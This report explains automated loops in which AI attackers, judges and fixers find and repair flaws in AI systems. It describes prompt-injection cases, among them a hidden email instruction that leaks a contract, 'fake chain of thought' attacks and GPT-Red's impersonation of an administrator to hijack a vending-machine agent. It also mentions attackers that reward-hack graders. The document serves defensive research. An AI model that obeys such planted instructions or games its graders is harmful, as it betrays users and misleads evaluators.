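# Closed loops where AI systems both find and fix AI vulnerabilities

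## The parts of a loop that finds and fixes flaws in AI systems

In a find-and-fix loop, automated systems search for flaws in an AI system, propose repairs and test them, with little human involvement. One system, the attacker, tries to make the target AI system misbehave. Another, the fixer, changes the target so that the attack stops working. If the original attack then fails, the loop accepts the repair, and people see only the cases that this check could not settle. The approach grew out of red-teaming, the practice of attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. Human specialists originally did this work by hand, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes manual red-teaming as too slow and costly for frequent or large-scale testing.

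The systems under attack are mostly products built on large language models, which produce text by predicting one token (a small piece of text) after another. Many of these products are now agents, meaning that the model can also act through tools such as a browser or a mail account. Two kinds of attack on them are common. In a jailbreak, a user coaxes the model into producing something its developers meant it to refuse. Ho's *Safeguarding AI against ‘jailbreaks’ and other prompt attacks* gives the example of a customer service tool coaxed into generating offensive content. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material an AI system reads, to make the system follow the attacker's instructions. The victim is usually the user, who may have done nothing unusual.

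Suppose an office worker uses an assistant that can read the inbox, draft replies and send mail. An outsider emails the worker and hides in the message an instruction to forward the latest contract to an outside address. When the worker asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads the hidden instruction, treats it as a request, and sends the contract. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar attack. An automated attacker put a malicious email into a user's inbox, and when the user asked the Atlas browser agent for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

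### From attack to acceptance

The attacker tries to find the flaw in the email assistant before an outsider does, using a copy of the system with a test inbox. It writes a message, lets the assistant process it, looks at what happened and tries again. OpenAI's attacker for Atlas does this in a simulator that returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions for each candidate message, so the attacker learns more from a failed attempt than just that it failed. A successful search ends in a proof of concept, an input or sequence of steps that demonstrates the flaw. For the email assistant, that would be the planted message and the worker's innocent request for a summary.

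A judge, which may be a program or another model, then decides whether the attack worked. For the email assistant, it would be enough for a short program to check the outbox and see whether the contract went to the outside address. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a system for attacking agents, uses this kind of judge, which inspects the state of the environment after each attempt. Other goals are harder to check. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) point out that an injection can aim at any behaviour the user did not want, even a reply in the wrong language, so no single grader covers them all. They therefore have a language model write a separate yes-or-no question for each goal.

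A successful injection is not always a vulnerability. Microsoft (2025) reserves that word for injections with a security impact, such as leaked data or an action the user never intended. If the hidden line had only made the assistant write its summary in rhyme, the judge could have recorded a success, but there would be little worth repairing. When an injection does have a security impact, the attacker and judge pass on a finding, which is the reported flaw and the evidence for it.

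The fixer starts from the finding and can change either the model or the tools it uses. To change the model, it could gather planted emails like this one, pair each with the behaviour the worker wanted (a plain summary, nothing forwarded), and train the assistant on the pairs until it ignores such instructions. Or it could restrict a tool, for instance by blocking emails to outside addresses until the worker clicks to confirm. In practice, developers combine the two. After the attacks on Atlas, OpenAI shipped a newly trained model and also strengthened the safeguards around it.

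The next part is the replay test, which checks whether the original proof of concept still works after the repair. The idea comes from ordinary software security. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that defenders also need exploitation, which people think of as an attacker's activity, because it helps to prove whether a fix worked.

But an attack can also fail because the fix broke the system. A fixer that deleted the worker's mail account would pass the replay test. *RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a loop where a "red" agent probes a system and reports what it found, a "blue" agent patches it, and a final check shows whether the flaw is gone. The target was ordinary software, a pharmacy management application with ten selected vulnerabilities. The experimenters counted true fixes, where the attack failed and the service still ran,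 separately from cases where the attack failed but the service might have broken. The gap between the two counts reached 60 percentage points in a comparison set-up where the agents cooperated. It stayed at zero in the adversarial loop, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the precision of the red agent's reports. The figures are coarse because they come from ten vulnerabilities in one application, but the distinction is still important for judging whether a fix worked.

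So the replay test must be paired with tests of ordinary use. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, count a repair as successful only if the software still builds, blocks every security test and passes every test of its normal functions. A repair that passes the automated checks is a plausible fix, but it is a correct fix only if it removes the underlying flaw and keeps the intended behaviour, which the replay test alone cannot show.

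The last step is to accept the repair, try again or call a person. In the loop that *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes, a flaw that persists goes back to the blue agent, which refines its patch in the next round. Retries need a limit. Huang and colleagues stopped after five rounds, or sooner if, for example, the number of vulnerabilities had not changed for three. In the email assistant example, the fixer's first patch blocks all outside mail. The replay comes out clean, but the worker can no longer answer customers, so the patch fails the check on ordinary use and the fixer tries again with the confirmation click. That version passes both checks and the loop accepts it. If the fixer had instead retrained the model, and the new model ignored the planted message in 49 out of 50 replays, a person would have to decide whether that was a pass, unless someone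 had set a threshold in advance.

### Learned behaviour and defective code

The awkward 49 out of 50 comes from a difference between two kinds of AI vulnerability. One is behaviour the model has learned, such as yielding to prompt injections or jailbreaks. The other is a defect in the code, tools and permissions around the model. The email assistant has both. Its model treated a stranger's text as a request, and the surrounding software allowed a model that reads strangers' mail to send documents anywhere.

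Engineers can often close a defect of the second kind for good, as they can with SQL injection. SQL is a language for querying databases, and careless websites used to paste whatever a visitor typed straight into a query, so a visitor could type a command and the database would run it. Parameterised queries fix this by keeping commands and data in separate channels, so the database never interprets a visitor's text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that prompt injection may never have such a fix, and calls language models "inherently confusable". The developer's instructions, the worker's request and the stranger's email all reach the model as one run of text, from which it predicts the next token. Training can make the model less likely to act on instructions in the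 stranger's email, but it doesn't create separate channels for instructions and data.

Microsoft calls the two sorts of defence probabilistic and deterministic. A probabilistic defence, such as retraining the email assistant, makes an attack less likely but does not stop every instance of it. A deterministic defence guarantees that a particular attack will fail, even when the system contains a model whose output varies from run to run. The confirmation click is deterministic because ordinary code requires the click, however persuasive the hidden text is.

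A replay test can miss a weakness that remains after retraining. Suppose the retrained assistant still obeys the planted message with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that *n* replays all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 2%, a single replay misses the weakness 98% of the time, and fifty replays all miss it about 36% of the time. An attacker needs only one success, and a hundred such emails have roughly an 87% chance of producing at least one. Srivastava and colleagues warn that a measured attack success rate, which they define as the share of probes that end in a failed, "jailbroken" response, applies only to the session that produced it and may not be reproducible, so even a rough value requires repeated runs.

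Restricting the tool takes away one thing a misled model can do, but leaves the model as easy to mislead as before. The guarantee covers only that route. After an outside researcher reported that an injection could leak data through images in a Microsoft product's output, Microsoft blocked the technique deterministically, then took similar steps against other leak routes, such as certain untrusted links. The restriction is also less convenient, since the worker now has to click. Still, David C advises designers to rely on such safeguards. He endorses the rule that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party, so an assistant reading mail from strangers should have no access to privileged tools.

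The two kinds of flaw are harder to separate in real products than in the definitions. Ma and colleagues examined 2,888 recorded vulnerabilities in 230 open-source AI components and found that only 116 related specifically to language models. Of these, 75 were conventional weaknesses in software built around a model, which an attacker could exploit without the model doing anything. The other 41 needed the model to act, for example by writing a malicious database query that the surrounding code then ran. Those 41 belong to both kinds, because the attack depends on both the model's behaviour and the code's failure to stop it. To remove randomness when testing repairs, Ma and colleagues replayed fixed malicious payloads instead of using a live model. That is a sensible way to check the code, but it doesn't test how readily a live model would produce such output.

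Huang and colleagues also ran their loop on a guardrail, a set of rules that screens what goes into and out of a chatbot. This is closer to learned behaviour than the pharmacy software was. The red agent wrote jailbreaks against the guardrail, and the blue agent ended up stopping 45% of attacks, compared with 90% for the software. The tasks and attackers differ too much for a strict comparison, but a lower rate for the guardrail is what one would expect if rewording an attack is easier than finding another hole in a patched program.

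### Neighbouring practices

People use similar words for several arrangements that lack part of the loop. In a one-off red-team exercise, the testers report the flaws they found, someone may or may not fix them, and nobody routinely attacks the repaired version. This is a serious gap for AI systems because each retraining produces a somewhat different model. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that red-teaming has to be cyclical, especially when the application changes structurally.

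A scanner that only reports flaws does not close the loop, because nothing gets repaired. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* describes its attacker as a "closed-loop" pipeline in a different sense: the loop runs between attack and judgement, and the refinements go into the next attack. Repair also requires more than a list of successful attacks. *Agent Hacks Agent* (Mao, Zheng and Wang, 2026) criticises existing tools for preserving benchmarks and attack programs, which record where attacks succeeded but omit the conditions that made the unsafe behaviour possible. A fixer that receives only such a record has to work out the cause for itself.

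The closest thing to a find-and-fix loop is automated repair in which a person approves every change. The two can be identical up to that last step. In a find-and-fix loop, nobody reviews the repairs that pass the automated checks, so those checks alone must catch any bad ones. Published accounts do not always make clear which kind of system a company runs. OpenAI writes of "scaling the discovery-to-fix loop" for Atlas and explains how new attacks feed into training, but does not state who or what approves a repair before release.

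### Early history, 2022 to 2024

The part of the loop that finds flaws came first. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model, the attacker, write questions for a chatbot, the target, while a classifier picked out the offensive replies. All three models came from DeepMind's Gopher family. The attacker wrote half a million questions without being shown any examples, and 3.7% of them (18,444) drew offensive replies. Training the attacker by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each offensive reply, raised the rate above 40%, but 78% of the resulting questions contained the word "invisible" because the attacker kept repeating one trick that worked. Perez and colleagues did not fix the chatbot in these experiments, but they suggested training attacker and target jointly, "repeatedly finding and fixing failures", and OpenAI's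 *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker trained in much that way.

Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) added the repair step in *MART* because, they argued, automatic red-teaming typically discovered risks without addressing them. Their attacker and target both started from a language model with 65 billion parameters. In each round, the attacker wrote new prompts, the target answered, and two other models scored the answers for safety and helpfulness. The attacker then trained on the prompts that had drawn unsafe answers, and the target trained on the answers that scored well on both measures. After four rounds, the target's violation rate on adversarial prompts had fallen by up to 84.7%, while its helpfulness on ordinary prompts held steady. *MART* did not include a replay test as this report uses the term, because it trained against attacks in bulk and measured an overall rate rather than repairing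 each flaw and testing each repair separately.

Work on ordinary software, rather than AI systems, provides more exact figures. In January 2024 Google described a pipeline that took in bugs, many of them found by fuzzing (feeding a program masses of generated inputs until something breaks). The pipeline prompted language models to write fixes, tested them and selected the best, and a person reviewed every fix it selected. It resolved 15% of the bugs it targeted.

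## When a reported flaw is real

A repair rate like the 15% from Google's 2024 pipeline is meaningful only if the bugs were real. Fuzzing largely ensures this, because it finds bugs by triggering crashes. A language model searching for flaws may only describe one, and a convincing description can still be wrong. A loop therefore has to confirm that a flaw is real before it can judge a repair.

### Conditions for a valid finding

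A finding is valid if the attack uses only what a real adversary could control, the harm occurred, and other people can reproduce it. In the email assistant example, suppose the attacker rewrites the developer's instructions and the assistant then forwards the contract. The harm occurred, but the finding is not valid because an outsider cannot change those instructions.

*Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) sets such limits for attacks on two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. The attacker may know the task, the harmful objective and which model is under test, and may inspect the agent's public tools, but cannot see the model's internals, private instructions or safety logic. In an indirect attack, the user's task stays fixed, and the attacker may edit only the piece of content that the scenario assigns to it, such as a web page or a tool's response. The attacker also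 cannot access the evaluation system, so it cannot succeed by tampering with the judge.

An automated attacker can break such limits without anyone noticing. PentesterLab (2026), a company that sells code review training and so has a reason to stress the risk, warns that agents can "miss preconditions, invent exploit paths and quietly change the rules". For example, if the test copy of the email assistant had its confirmation click switched off, every successful theft of a contract would depend on a setting that real users never have.

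The target's reply doesn't reliably show whether it took a harmful action. The assistant may say it forwarded a contract when the outbox is empty, or it may send the contract and reply with only a summary. With a jailbreak, the harm is in the text itself. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) cites the standard of an earlier benchmark, StrongREJECT, under which an answer must give meaningful help with the harmful request, not just avoid refusing it.

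Testers have to allow for chance when reproducing a flaw, as in the replay test, so they need to reproduce a failure rate rather than a single result. In CART, the judge rates each failure's reproducibility from 1 to 5, along with its severity and reach. The reproducibility rating is a model's estimate and can't replace running the attack again.

### Checks that look for an effect

An execution check looks for an observable effect, such as data leaving a system. Google's PageBreak is a large example, though it works on web applications rather than AI systems. It began as a pilot in November 2025 and became a full internal tool in January 2026, according to *Googleův PageBreak našel stovky chyb. Každou musel nejdřív dokázat* (Česáková, 2026). Its AI agent looks for ways an adversary might trigger dangerous behaviour, then passes each hypothesis to a specialised validator, which AI did not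 write. The validator tries the attack in a running environment.

PageBreak is known mostly for finding cross-site scripting flaws, which let an outsider's code run in a visitor's browser as if it belonged to the site. The validator confirms such a flaw only if a test script runs. Google reports more than 500 confirmed flaws of this type in its own applications, and almost no false alarms for the types of flaw the validator checks. It has not published a full list of the affected applications or a breakdown by severity, so outsiders cannot tell how much the 500 mattered.

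A planted canary can serve a similar purpose for AI agents. It is a distinctive marker that appears in the agent's actions only if the agent followed the injected instruction. Zhang and colleagues combine canaries with mock versions of email, files, databases and other tools, which record what the agent tried to do without affecting anything real.

An execution check can detect only the effects its designers anticipated. A program that watches the email assistant's outbox will miss a contract sent through another tool. The check also does not establish that the attack was realistic, since the validator will confirm a working proof of concept even if it starts with administrator rights. PageBreak's low rate of false alarms is therefore strong evidence that the effects are real, but weaker evidence about how easily an outsider could cause them.

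### Models as judges

When the harm lies in the meaning of a text, there may be no effect to check for, so a loop needs a model to read and judge the transcript. Zhang and colleagues note that such judges can be sensitive to the order and length of answers, the wording of the grading rules, and whether the text resembles their own output.

Six other models reviewed 282 cases from a run in which Kimi K2.6 had served as attacker, target and judge, to measure its reliability as a judge. The reviewers agreed with its pass-or-fail verdict in 98.9% of 1,692 reviews and accepted the whole judgement, including its reasoning and evidence, in 97.5%. Full acceptance fell to 89.7% for cases about whether the target had expressed the right degree of uncertainty, where the rules leave more room for interpretation.

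These percentages measure agreement. Measuring an error rate would require trusted answers to compare with. The reviewers were all language models, so they could share the judge's mistakes. They also saw the judge's original judgement after making their own assessment, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using a set of human-labelled cases before making absolute claims about safety.

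Even if the 1.1% disagreement were the judge's true error rate, many of its findings could still be false. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 attacks succeed and that the judge is wrong 1.1% of the time in both directions. It will flag about 99 of the successful attacks, but also about 109 of the 9,900 that failed, so more than half of its findings will be false. If 5,000 of the attacks had succeeded, only about 1% of its findings would be false. When a loop repairs its target well, fewer attacks succeed, so false findings become a larger share of what reaches the fixer even if the judge's error rate stays the same.

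A judge also influences what the attacker looks for next. Zhang and colleagues tried every pairing of seven models as attacker and judge, with Kimi K2.6 always the target. When GPT-5.5 was the attacker, the failure rate (the share of tests the judge marked as failures) was 27.7% with Claude Opus 4.8 as judge and 77.0% with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. That gap reflects more than a difference in strictness, because each verdict affects which attacks are tried later. When all seven judges scored the same stored prompts and responses, their failure rates ranged only from 0% to 5.5%, though two judges marked no failures in material where another marked several. A fall in the failure rate after a repair is therefore hard to interpret if the judge has also changed.

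The judge can be attacked too, because it reads material that the attacker wrote. EthiBench, a benchmark for agents that test software security, uses a language model to match the flaws an agent reports with those that experts had already identified. PentesterLab (2026) points out that the agent's untrusted report goes straight into the judge's prompt. The email assistant is vulnerable for the same reason.

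### Repeated tests and human checks

A single successful attack can be luck, so Mao and colleagues require their attacker to repeat it. Their system, AHA, stores "vulnerability concepts" rather than attacks alone. Each concept includes an explanation of why an attack works, the condition that makes it possible, and an observation that would refute the explanation. The attacker must commit to its hypothesis before it writes the attack, so it can't invent an explanation afterwards. The attack then runs in a fresh sandbox, the benchmark's own judge decides whether harm occurred, and another model labels the hypothesis confirmed, falsified or inconclusive.

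A concept is counted only if it has at least 3 confirmations and (*c* + 1)/(*n* + 2) is at least 0.6, where *c* is the number of confirmations and *n* is the number of conclusive tests. Three confirmations and one refutation give 0.67, which passes, but a second refutation lowers the score to 0.57, which fails. The benchmark's judge must also have scored at least one of the confirming runs as a success. The explanation still depends on a model's reading of the record, even where a program has checked the harm.

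AHA found 117 concepts across two agents, three underlying models and three benchmarks, with 574 confirmations and 85 falsifications. The share of falsifications is low, about 13%, partly because the entry rule keeps out concepts with poor records. Results on test cases that the search had not used are better evidence. Mao and colleagues allowed one attack per case, with no retries or feedback, and measured the share of cases in which the judge recorded harm. AHA's average attack success rate was 47.0%, compared with 32.8% for the strongest competing search method.

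Success during the search was a poor guide to success on new cases. AHA includes a critic, a model that reviews the collected concepts every ten rounds for problems such as reward hacking, where an attack exploits the scoring instead of a real weakness. In one setting, removing the critic barely changed success during the search, from 74.00% to 72.46%, but cut success on held-out cases by 17.78 points. Not waiting for repeated confirmation had a smaller effect, lowering held-out success by about four points on average.

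Confirming the cause also gives a fixer somewhere to start, though it doesn't guarantee a repair. Mao and colleagues wrote patches for the conditions behind the attacks, for example by checking authorisation before a privileged action. On one benchmark, AgentHazard, the combined patches lowered the attack success rate by 41.11 points, to 14.44 points below the rate for the best general-purpose defence they tried. But about a third of the attacks still worked.

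Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, puts people at the end of its pipeline. Google Cloud's *Staying Ahead of Adversarial AI Through Agentic Source Code Review* (2026) presents the Agentic Vulnerability Discovery Harness (AVDH) as a tool for finding exploitable flaws in source code. Like PageBreak, it examines ordinary software. Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* describes its stages. One agent first maps the code and drafts a threat model, which a person reviews. Other agents find where outside input enters, gather the relevant permission checks and propose possible flaws. Several more then assess each proposal, using settings chosen to vary their reasoning, and a final agent sorts the proposals into confirmed, disproven and rejected.

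A "confirmed" finding doesn't count until a consultant has reproduced the exploit and checked that no overlooked safeguard blocks it. The safeguard check helps show whether the exploit is realistic, which an execution check can miss. In its first ten months, AVDH analyzed tens of millions of lines of code and reported tens of thousands of possible flaws. During one investigation into stolen company code, it found more than 100 verified, high-severity flaws in two days. Its work has led to 12 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities), and about a dozen more flaws are going through disclosure. Dividing the number of CVEs by the number of possible flaws would not give a success rate, because flaws in a client's private code normally receive no CVE.

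### What false findings cost

False findings take up people's time. *Google 推 AI 系統 PageBreak 自動揪自家應用程式安全漏洞* (何, 2026) reports that Google has complained of security teams being swamped by poor AI-written reports, known as "AI slop". Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, are badly placed to handle these reports, since a model can write one much faster than a person can refute it. TechRepublic's *Google Bug Hunter Claims $500K From AI-Assisted Vulnerability Pipeline* argues that companies that pay outsiders for valid reports also still need reviewers to confirm that flaws are exploitable and to keep noisy reports away from engineers. Google Cloud's *Vulnerability management with AI* advises companies to decide which assets matter most before scanning, so that the results do not overwhelm the people who sort them.

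Execution checks can remove many of these reports before anyone has to read them, but they help organisations that check their own findings more than maintainers who receive reports from strangers. PageBreak uses such checks, and Google says its bug-hunting agent Big Sleep does too. In Ammon News' *Google says its AI-based bug hunter found 20 security vulnerabilities*, a company spokesperson says that the agent found and reproduced each flaw without human help, and that an expert reviewed the results before Google reported them. A stranger who sends a report to a maintainer may have run no check. The maintainer can insist on a working proof of concept, but someone still has to run it and decide whether its assumptions are realistic.

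False findings have different consequences when an automated fixer acts on them. Google plans to connect PageBreak to CodeMender, its automated repair tool, so that a detected flaw comes with a suggested fix. If a validator checks the findings first, few false ones should get through. A loop that relies on a model's verdict has less protection, and the replay test will not help much, because an attack that never worked will fail again after any change and the loop will record a successful repair.

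If the judge mistakes an ordinary summary of a contract for a leak, the fixer might train the email assistant to refuse to summarise any message that mentions a contract. The replay would pass, but the office worker would lose a useful function even though there was no leak to fix. Tests of ordinary use would catch the mistake only if they included such a message. Zhang and colleagues count excessive refusal as a separate type of failure, so an attacker like theirs could find the new problem in a later round, though fixing it would require another repair.

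### Missed flaws and claims of coverage

Missed flaws are harder to count than false findings because they leave reviewers with nothing to check. In early 2026 Google built a system of agents that used its Gemini model to search Chrome's code. SecurityWeek reports that the system found a way out of the browser's protective sandbox that had been there for 13 years. Google fixed 1,072 security defects in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 releases combined. The earlier, lower counts could not have revealed how many defects remained.

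Testers can estimate what a search misses by running it on software whose flaws they already know. Mandiant built artificial codebases with deliberate vulnerabilities because models may have seen public collections of known flaws in training and could be recalling the answers. EthiBench uses 108 flaws that experts identified in deliberately vulnerable targets. PentesterLab cautions that the list of known flaws may be incomplete, in which case a correct discovery could count as a false alarm. Planted flaws are also limited to the kinds people thought to plant, so a high score may not carry over to unfamiliar kinds.

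A second method is to compare different searches of the same target. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the target's average failure rate across the seven judges was 57.83% when GPT-5.5 attacked and 12.74% when Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did. Anyone using only the weaker attacker would have thought the target much safer. This also matters for the paper's main results, which used Claude Opus 4.8 as attacker and Gemini as judge. In the pairing experiment, that combination recorded failures in 9.7% of tests, against 77.0% when GPT-5.5 attacked and the judge was the same.

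Mao and colleagues' results are a reason for similar caution. They sorted their 117 concepts into eight families, but testing a single combination of agent, model and benchmark revealed fewer than four families on average. On one benchmark, attacks that were already public did slightly better than AHA's own, so even AHA, the strongest search method in the study, underused known routes.

How an attacker chooses its tests also limits what its results can show. CART counts the tests (*n*) and failures (*f*) in each of 12 risk categories. To choose the next test, it draws a random number for each category from a Beta(*f* + 1, *n* − *f* + 1) distribution and picks the category with the highest draw. This tends to favor categories with many failures, but those with few tests can still be picked because their draws vary widely. In one run of 99 tests, the first 12 covered every category and found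 no failures. Of the remaining 87, 58 went to the two weakest categories. This is a sensible way to find failures, but as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the resulting failure rate is not an estimate of how often users will encounter them.

A search can also be incomplete after its failure rate stops changing. With GPT-5.5 as attacker, the average rate changed by only 0.10 points between 225 and 285 tests, but by then each search had settled into its own pattern, and the judges still disagreed by almost 50 points. The flaws that AI finds may also be unrepresentative of those that exist. Kovacs (2026), in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*, reports that they are more likely than others to allow remote code execution, which lets an adversary run programs on someone else's machine. That could be because agents are good at finding such flaws, or because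 people point them at software where such flaws are common.

A claim of coverage is most credible when it names the types of flaw and routes of attack that the search included, and when the same search has found comparable flaws elsewhere. For example, PageBreak found only two flaws in applications built on Google's "high-assurance" web framework, which is meant to prevent such flaws by design. A count that low could mean either that the software is safe or that the search was poor. Since PageBreak had found hundreds of flaws in other Google applications, safe software is the better explanation, at least for the types of flaw that its validator can test.

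## Fixing the model by training it on the attacks found

When a loop confirms a flaw in the model's learned behaviour, the fixer usually repairs it with adversarial training, which trains the model on successful attacks until they stop working. Developers often use reinforcement learning for this. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The email assistant should score well only if it ignores the hidden instruction and still gives the worker the summary, because a model that did nothing would resist the attack but be useless.

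The training also needs many attacks. OpenAI argues that existing collections, which come from human testers, prompted models and real incidents, are too small. A model soon learns to resist the patterns in them but stays vulnerable to an adversary who tries something else. One way to get more attacks is self-play, in which an attacking model and a defending model train against each other, so the attacker has to find new attacks as the old ones stop working.

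### How GPT-Red learned to attack

The main published case is GPT-Red, an attacker model that OpenAI presented in July 2026. OpenAI built it from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used roughly as much computing power on it as on the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that outsiders cannot use it.

Most of the training tasks are ordinary ones that OpenAI already used to teach its models useful work, with a place added for the attacker to insert text. Suppose the task is to summarise an inbox. The training program picks a defending model, chooses where the outside text will enter (here, the body of one email) and gives the attacker a goal, such as getting a private file sent to an outside address. The attacker sees the user's latest request and the original email. It drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, looks at the result and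 revises. Only the attack it finally submits counts. The program checks that this attack obeys the rules, puts it in the email and lets the defender continue the task. Then it scores and updates both models.

The attacker and the defender have separate rewards. The attacker earns a reward if its attack achieves the goal, and the defender earns one if it ignores the attack and completes the user's task. If the defender spots the planted message but never writes the summary the user asked for, neither earns a reward. For jailbreak tasks, a grader instead gives a single score for how close the reply comes to the most harmful answer possible, which the attacker tries to raise and the defender tries to lower.

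GPT-Red gets no reward for an attack that breaks the rules. It may change one tool response or a few unprivileged files, but not, for example, the file where a user keeps standing instructions for a coding agent. Ordinary code and language models enforce these limits, and sometimes limits on format and length. In jailbreak tasks, the checks also reject prompts that already contain the harmful material and only ask for a translation, since the answer would give the user nothing new. Without such checks, the attacker would learn to cheat and the defender would train on attacks that no outsider could carry out. OpenAI judged the checks "highly effective" based on a qualitative review, but its paper gives no error rate.

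Some bad cases got past the graders. In one task, the developer's instructions banned Unicode symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The grading code counted the Chinese characters as a violation. OpenAI describes ambiguous cases like this as common tricks of its attackers. They make harmful training data because a defender that loses points for answering in Chinese may learn to avoid it.

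### One defender or many

Automated attackers tend to repeat a single kind of attack, as the DeepMind attacker did with its "invisible" questions in 2022. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes earlier systems as either repeating known strategies or producing new ones that didn't work. In GPT-Red's preliminary experiments, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks when it trained against only one defender.

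Adding more defenders helped because they had different weaknesses. An attack that beats one model may fail against another, so the attacker does better by probing each opponent than by repeating the same attack. To check this, OpenAI trained an attacker against nine fixed models and then tried each successful attack on the other eight. Some attacks failed on the other models, which suggests that the attacker had fitted them to particular targets. OpenAI gives no figures for the single-defender runs, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

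Continuing to train the defender also helps. OpenAI found that attackers trained against an unchanging defender did worse against other defenders. In self-play, the attacker's success rose and fell as it found a strategy, the defender learned to resist it, and the attacker switched to another. Simple commands to ignore earlier instructions appeared early in training. More elaborate attacks emerged later, including the "fake chain of thought", where the planted text imitates the model's private reasoning so that the model follows the attacker's plan as if it were its own.

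The clearest evidence that this repairs the model better comes from a controlled experiment. OpenAI trained a smaller model against three kinds of attacker: a fixed one, a fixed one that could test and revise its attacks, and one that learned through self-play. The model trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and became the most robust on tests it had not trained on. These tests covered only direct prompt injection, in which the user, rather than a third party, tries to override the developer's instructions.

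### GPT-Red against people

To compare GPT-Red with human attackers, OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios of a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The target was GPT-5.1, and the scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human competitors.

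Part of that gap comes from testing attacks on the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack without access to the target, and much better when it could try attacks and revise them. GPT-Red did better still, so its training also helped. But the scenarios were fixed in advance, and OpenAI notes that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

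GPT-Red also successfully attacked a real product, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it posed as a trusted administrator and got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. It also got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the flaws, and new safeguards were being tested when it published the results.

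### How well GPT-5.6 resists

OpenAI finished training GPT-Red, then used it to write prompt injections for training GPT-5.6, which was not one of the models GPT-Red had trained against. The table shows GPT-5.6's results on the main tests in OpenAI's paper.

| Test | Who wrote the attacks | What GPT-5.6 had not trained on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks, sent as direct injections | An OpenAI attacker that specialised in them | These particular attacks | Resisted 95.9%, against 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
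| Rerun of the 2025 competition scenarios | GPT-Red, with repeated access to the target | The scenarios | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Held-out indirect injections | OpenAI's automated attackers | The strongest attacks, some datasets, and all agentic coding tasks | Resisted between 50% and 89%, depending on the set |
| Stored attacks from the 2025 competition | Human competitors | The attacks and scenarios | Resisted 100%, after people corrected one grading error |

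In the first three tests, the attacks came from GPT-Red or closely related attackers, which had also supplied the training data. The low failure rates therefore mainly show that GPT-5.6 resists attackers of that family, and a different attacker might have more success. The human attacks are independent of GPT-Red, but people wrote them for older models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6, so the perfect score is in effect the result of a large replay test.

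The middle two results look inconsistent because they measure different things. The rerun averages over all of GPT-Red's attempts, including weak ones. For one of the held-out sets, OpenAI sorted GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. Resisting more than half of the attacks in such a demanding test is an achievement. Grading errors and ambiguities also keep some scores below 100% for any model.

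The jump from 5.2% to 95.9% does not isolate the effect of the repair, because OpenAI changed much else between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6. GPT-5.1 does provide a baseline without this training, since it had not trained on attacks from a strong automated attacker. OpenAI began using forerunners of GPT-Red to train its models with GPT-5.2, according to its paper, or GPT-5.3, according to its announcement. The controlled experiment on the smaller model is better evidence that the repair caused the improvement, but weaker evidence of how large the effect is in a finished product.

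OpenAI says GPT-Red has had less training on tasks that involve images, attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and jailbreaks. Nearly all the results above are about text-based prompt injection, so they give little reason to expect similar robustness in those areas.

### Results for the GPT-6 models

OpenAI continued using this method with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect injections, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell about 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

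An outside benchmark showed a smaller improvement. The security company Gray Swan tested both models on 1,810 attacks selected from its public competitions in 2026. It estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a given goal would succeed as 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra, which had its safeguards switched on. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, those figures would correspond to about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, an improvement of three to four times. The comparison is rough because the attempts are not really independent and the two tests cover different tasks. Still, a smaller improvement on this benchmark would be expected if part of Astra's gain is specific to attacks like GPT-Red's.

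OpenAI separated training from testing more carefully for jailbreaks. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. So did all the attacks in a harder test, in which the attacker could adapt over several turns and a model succeeded only if it withstood every attempt. Astra did better on this harder test than earlier models. Although OpenAI ran the test itself, this result is stronger evidence of general improvement than another high score against GPT-Red would be.

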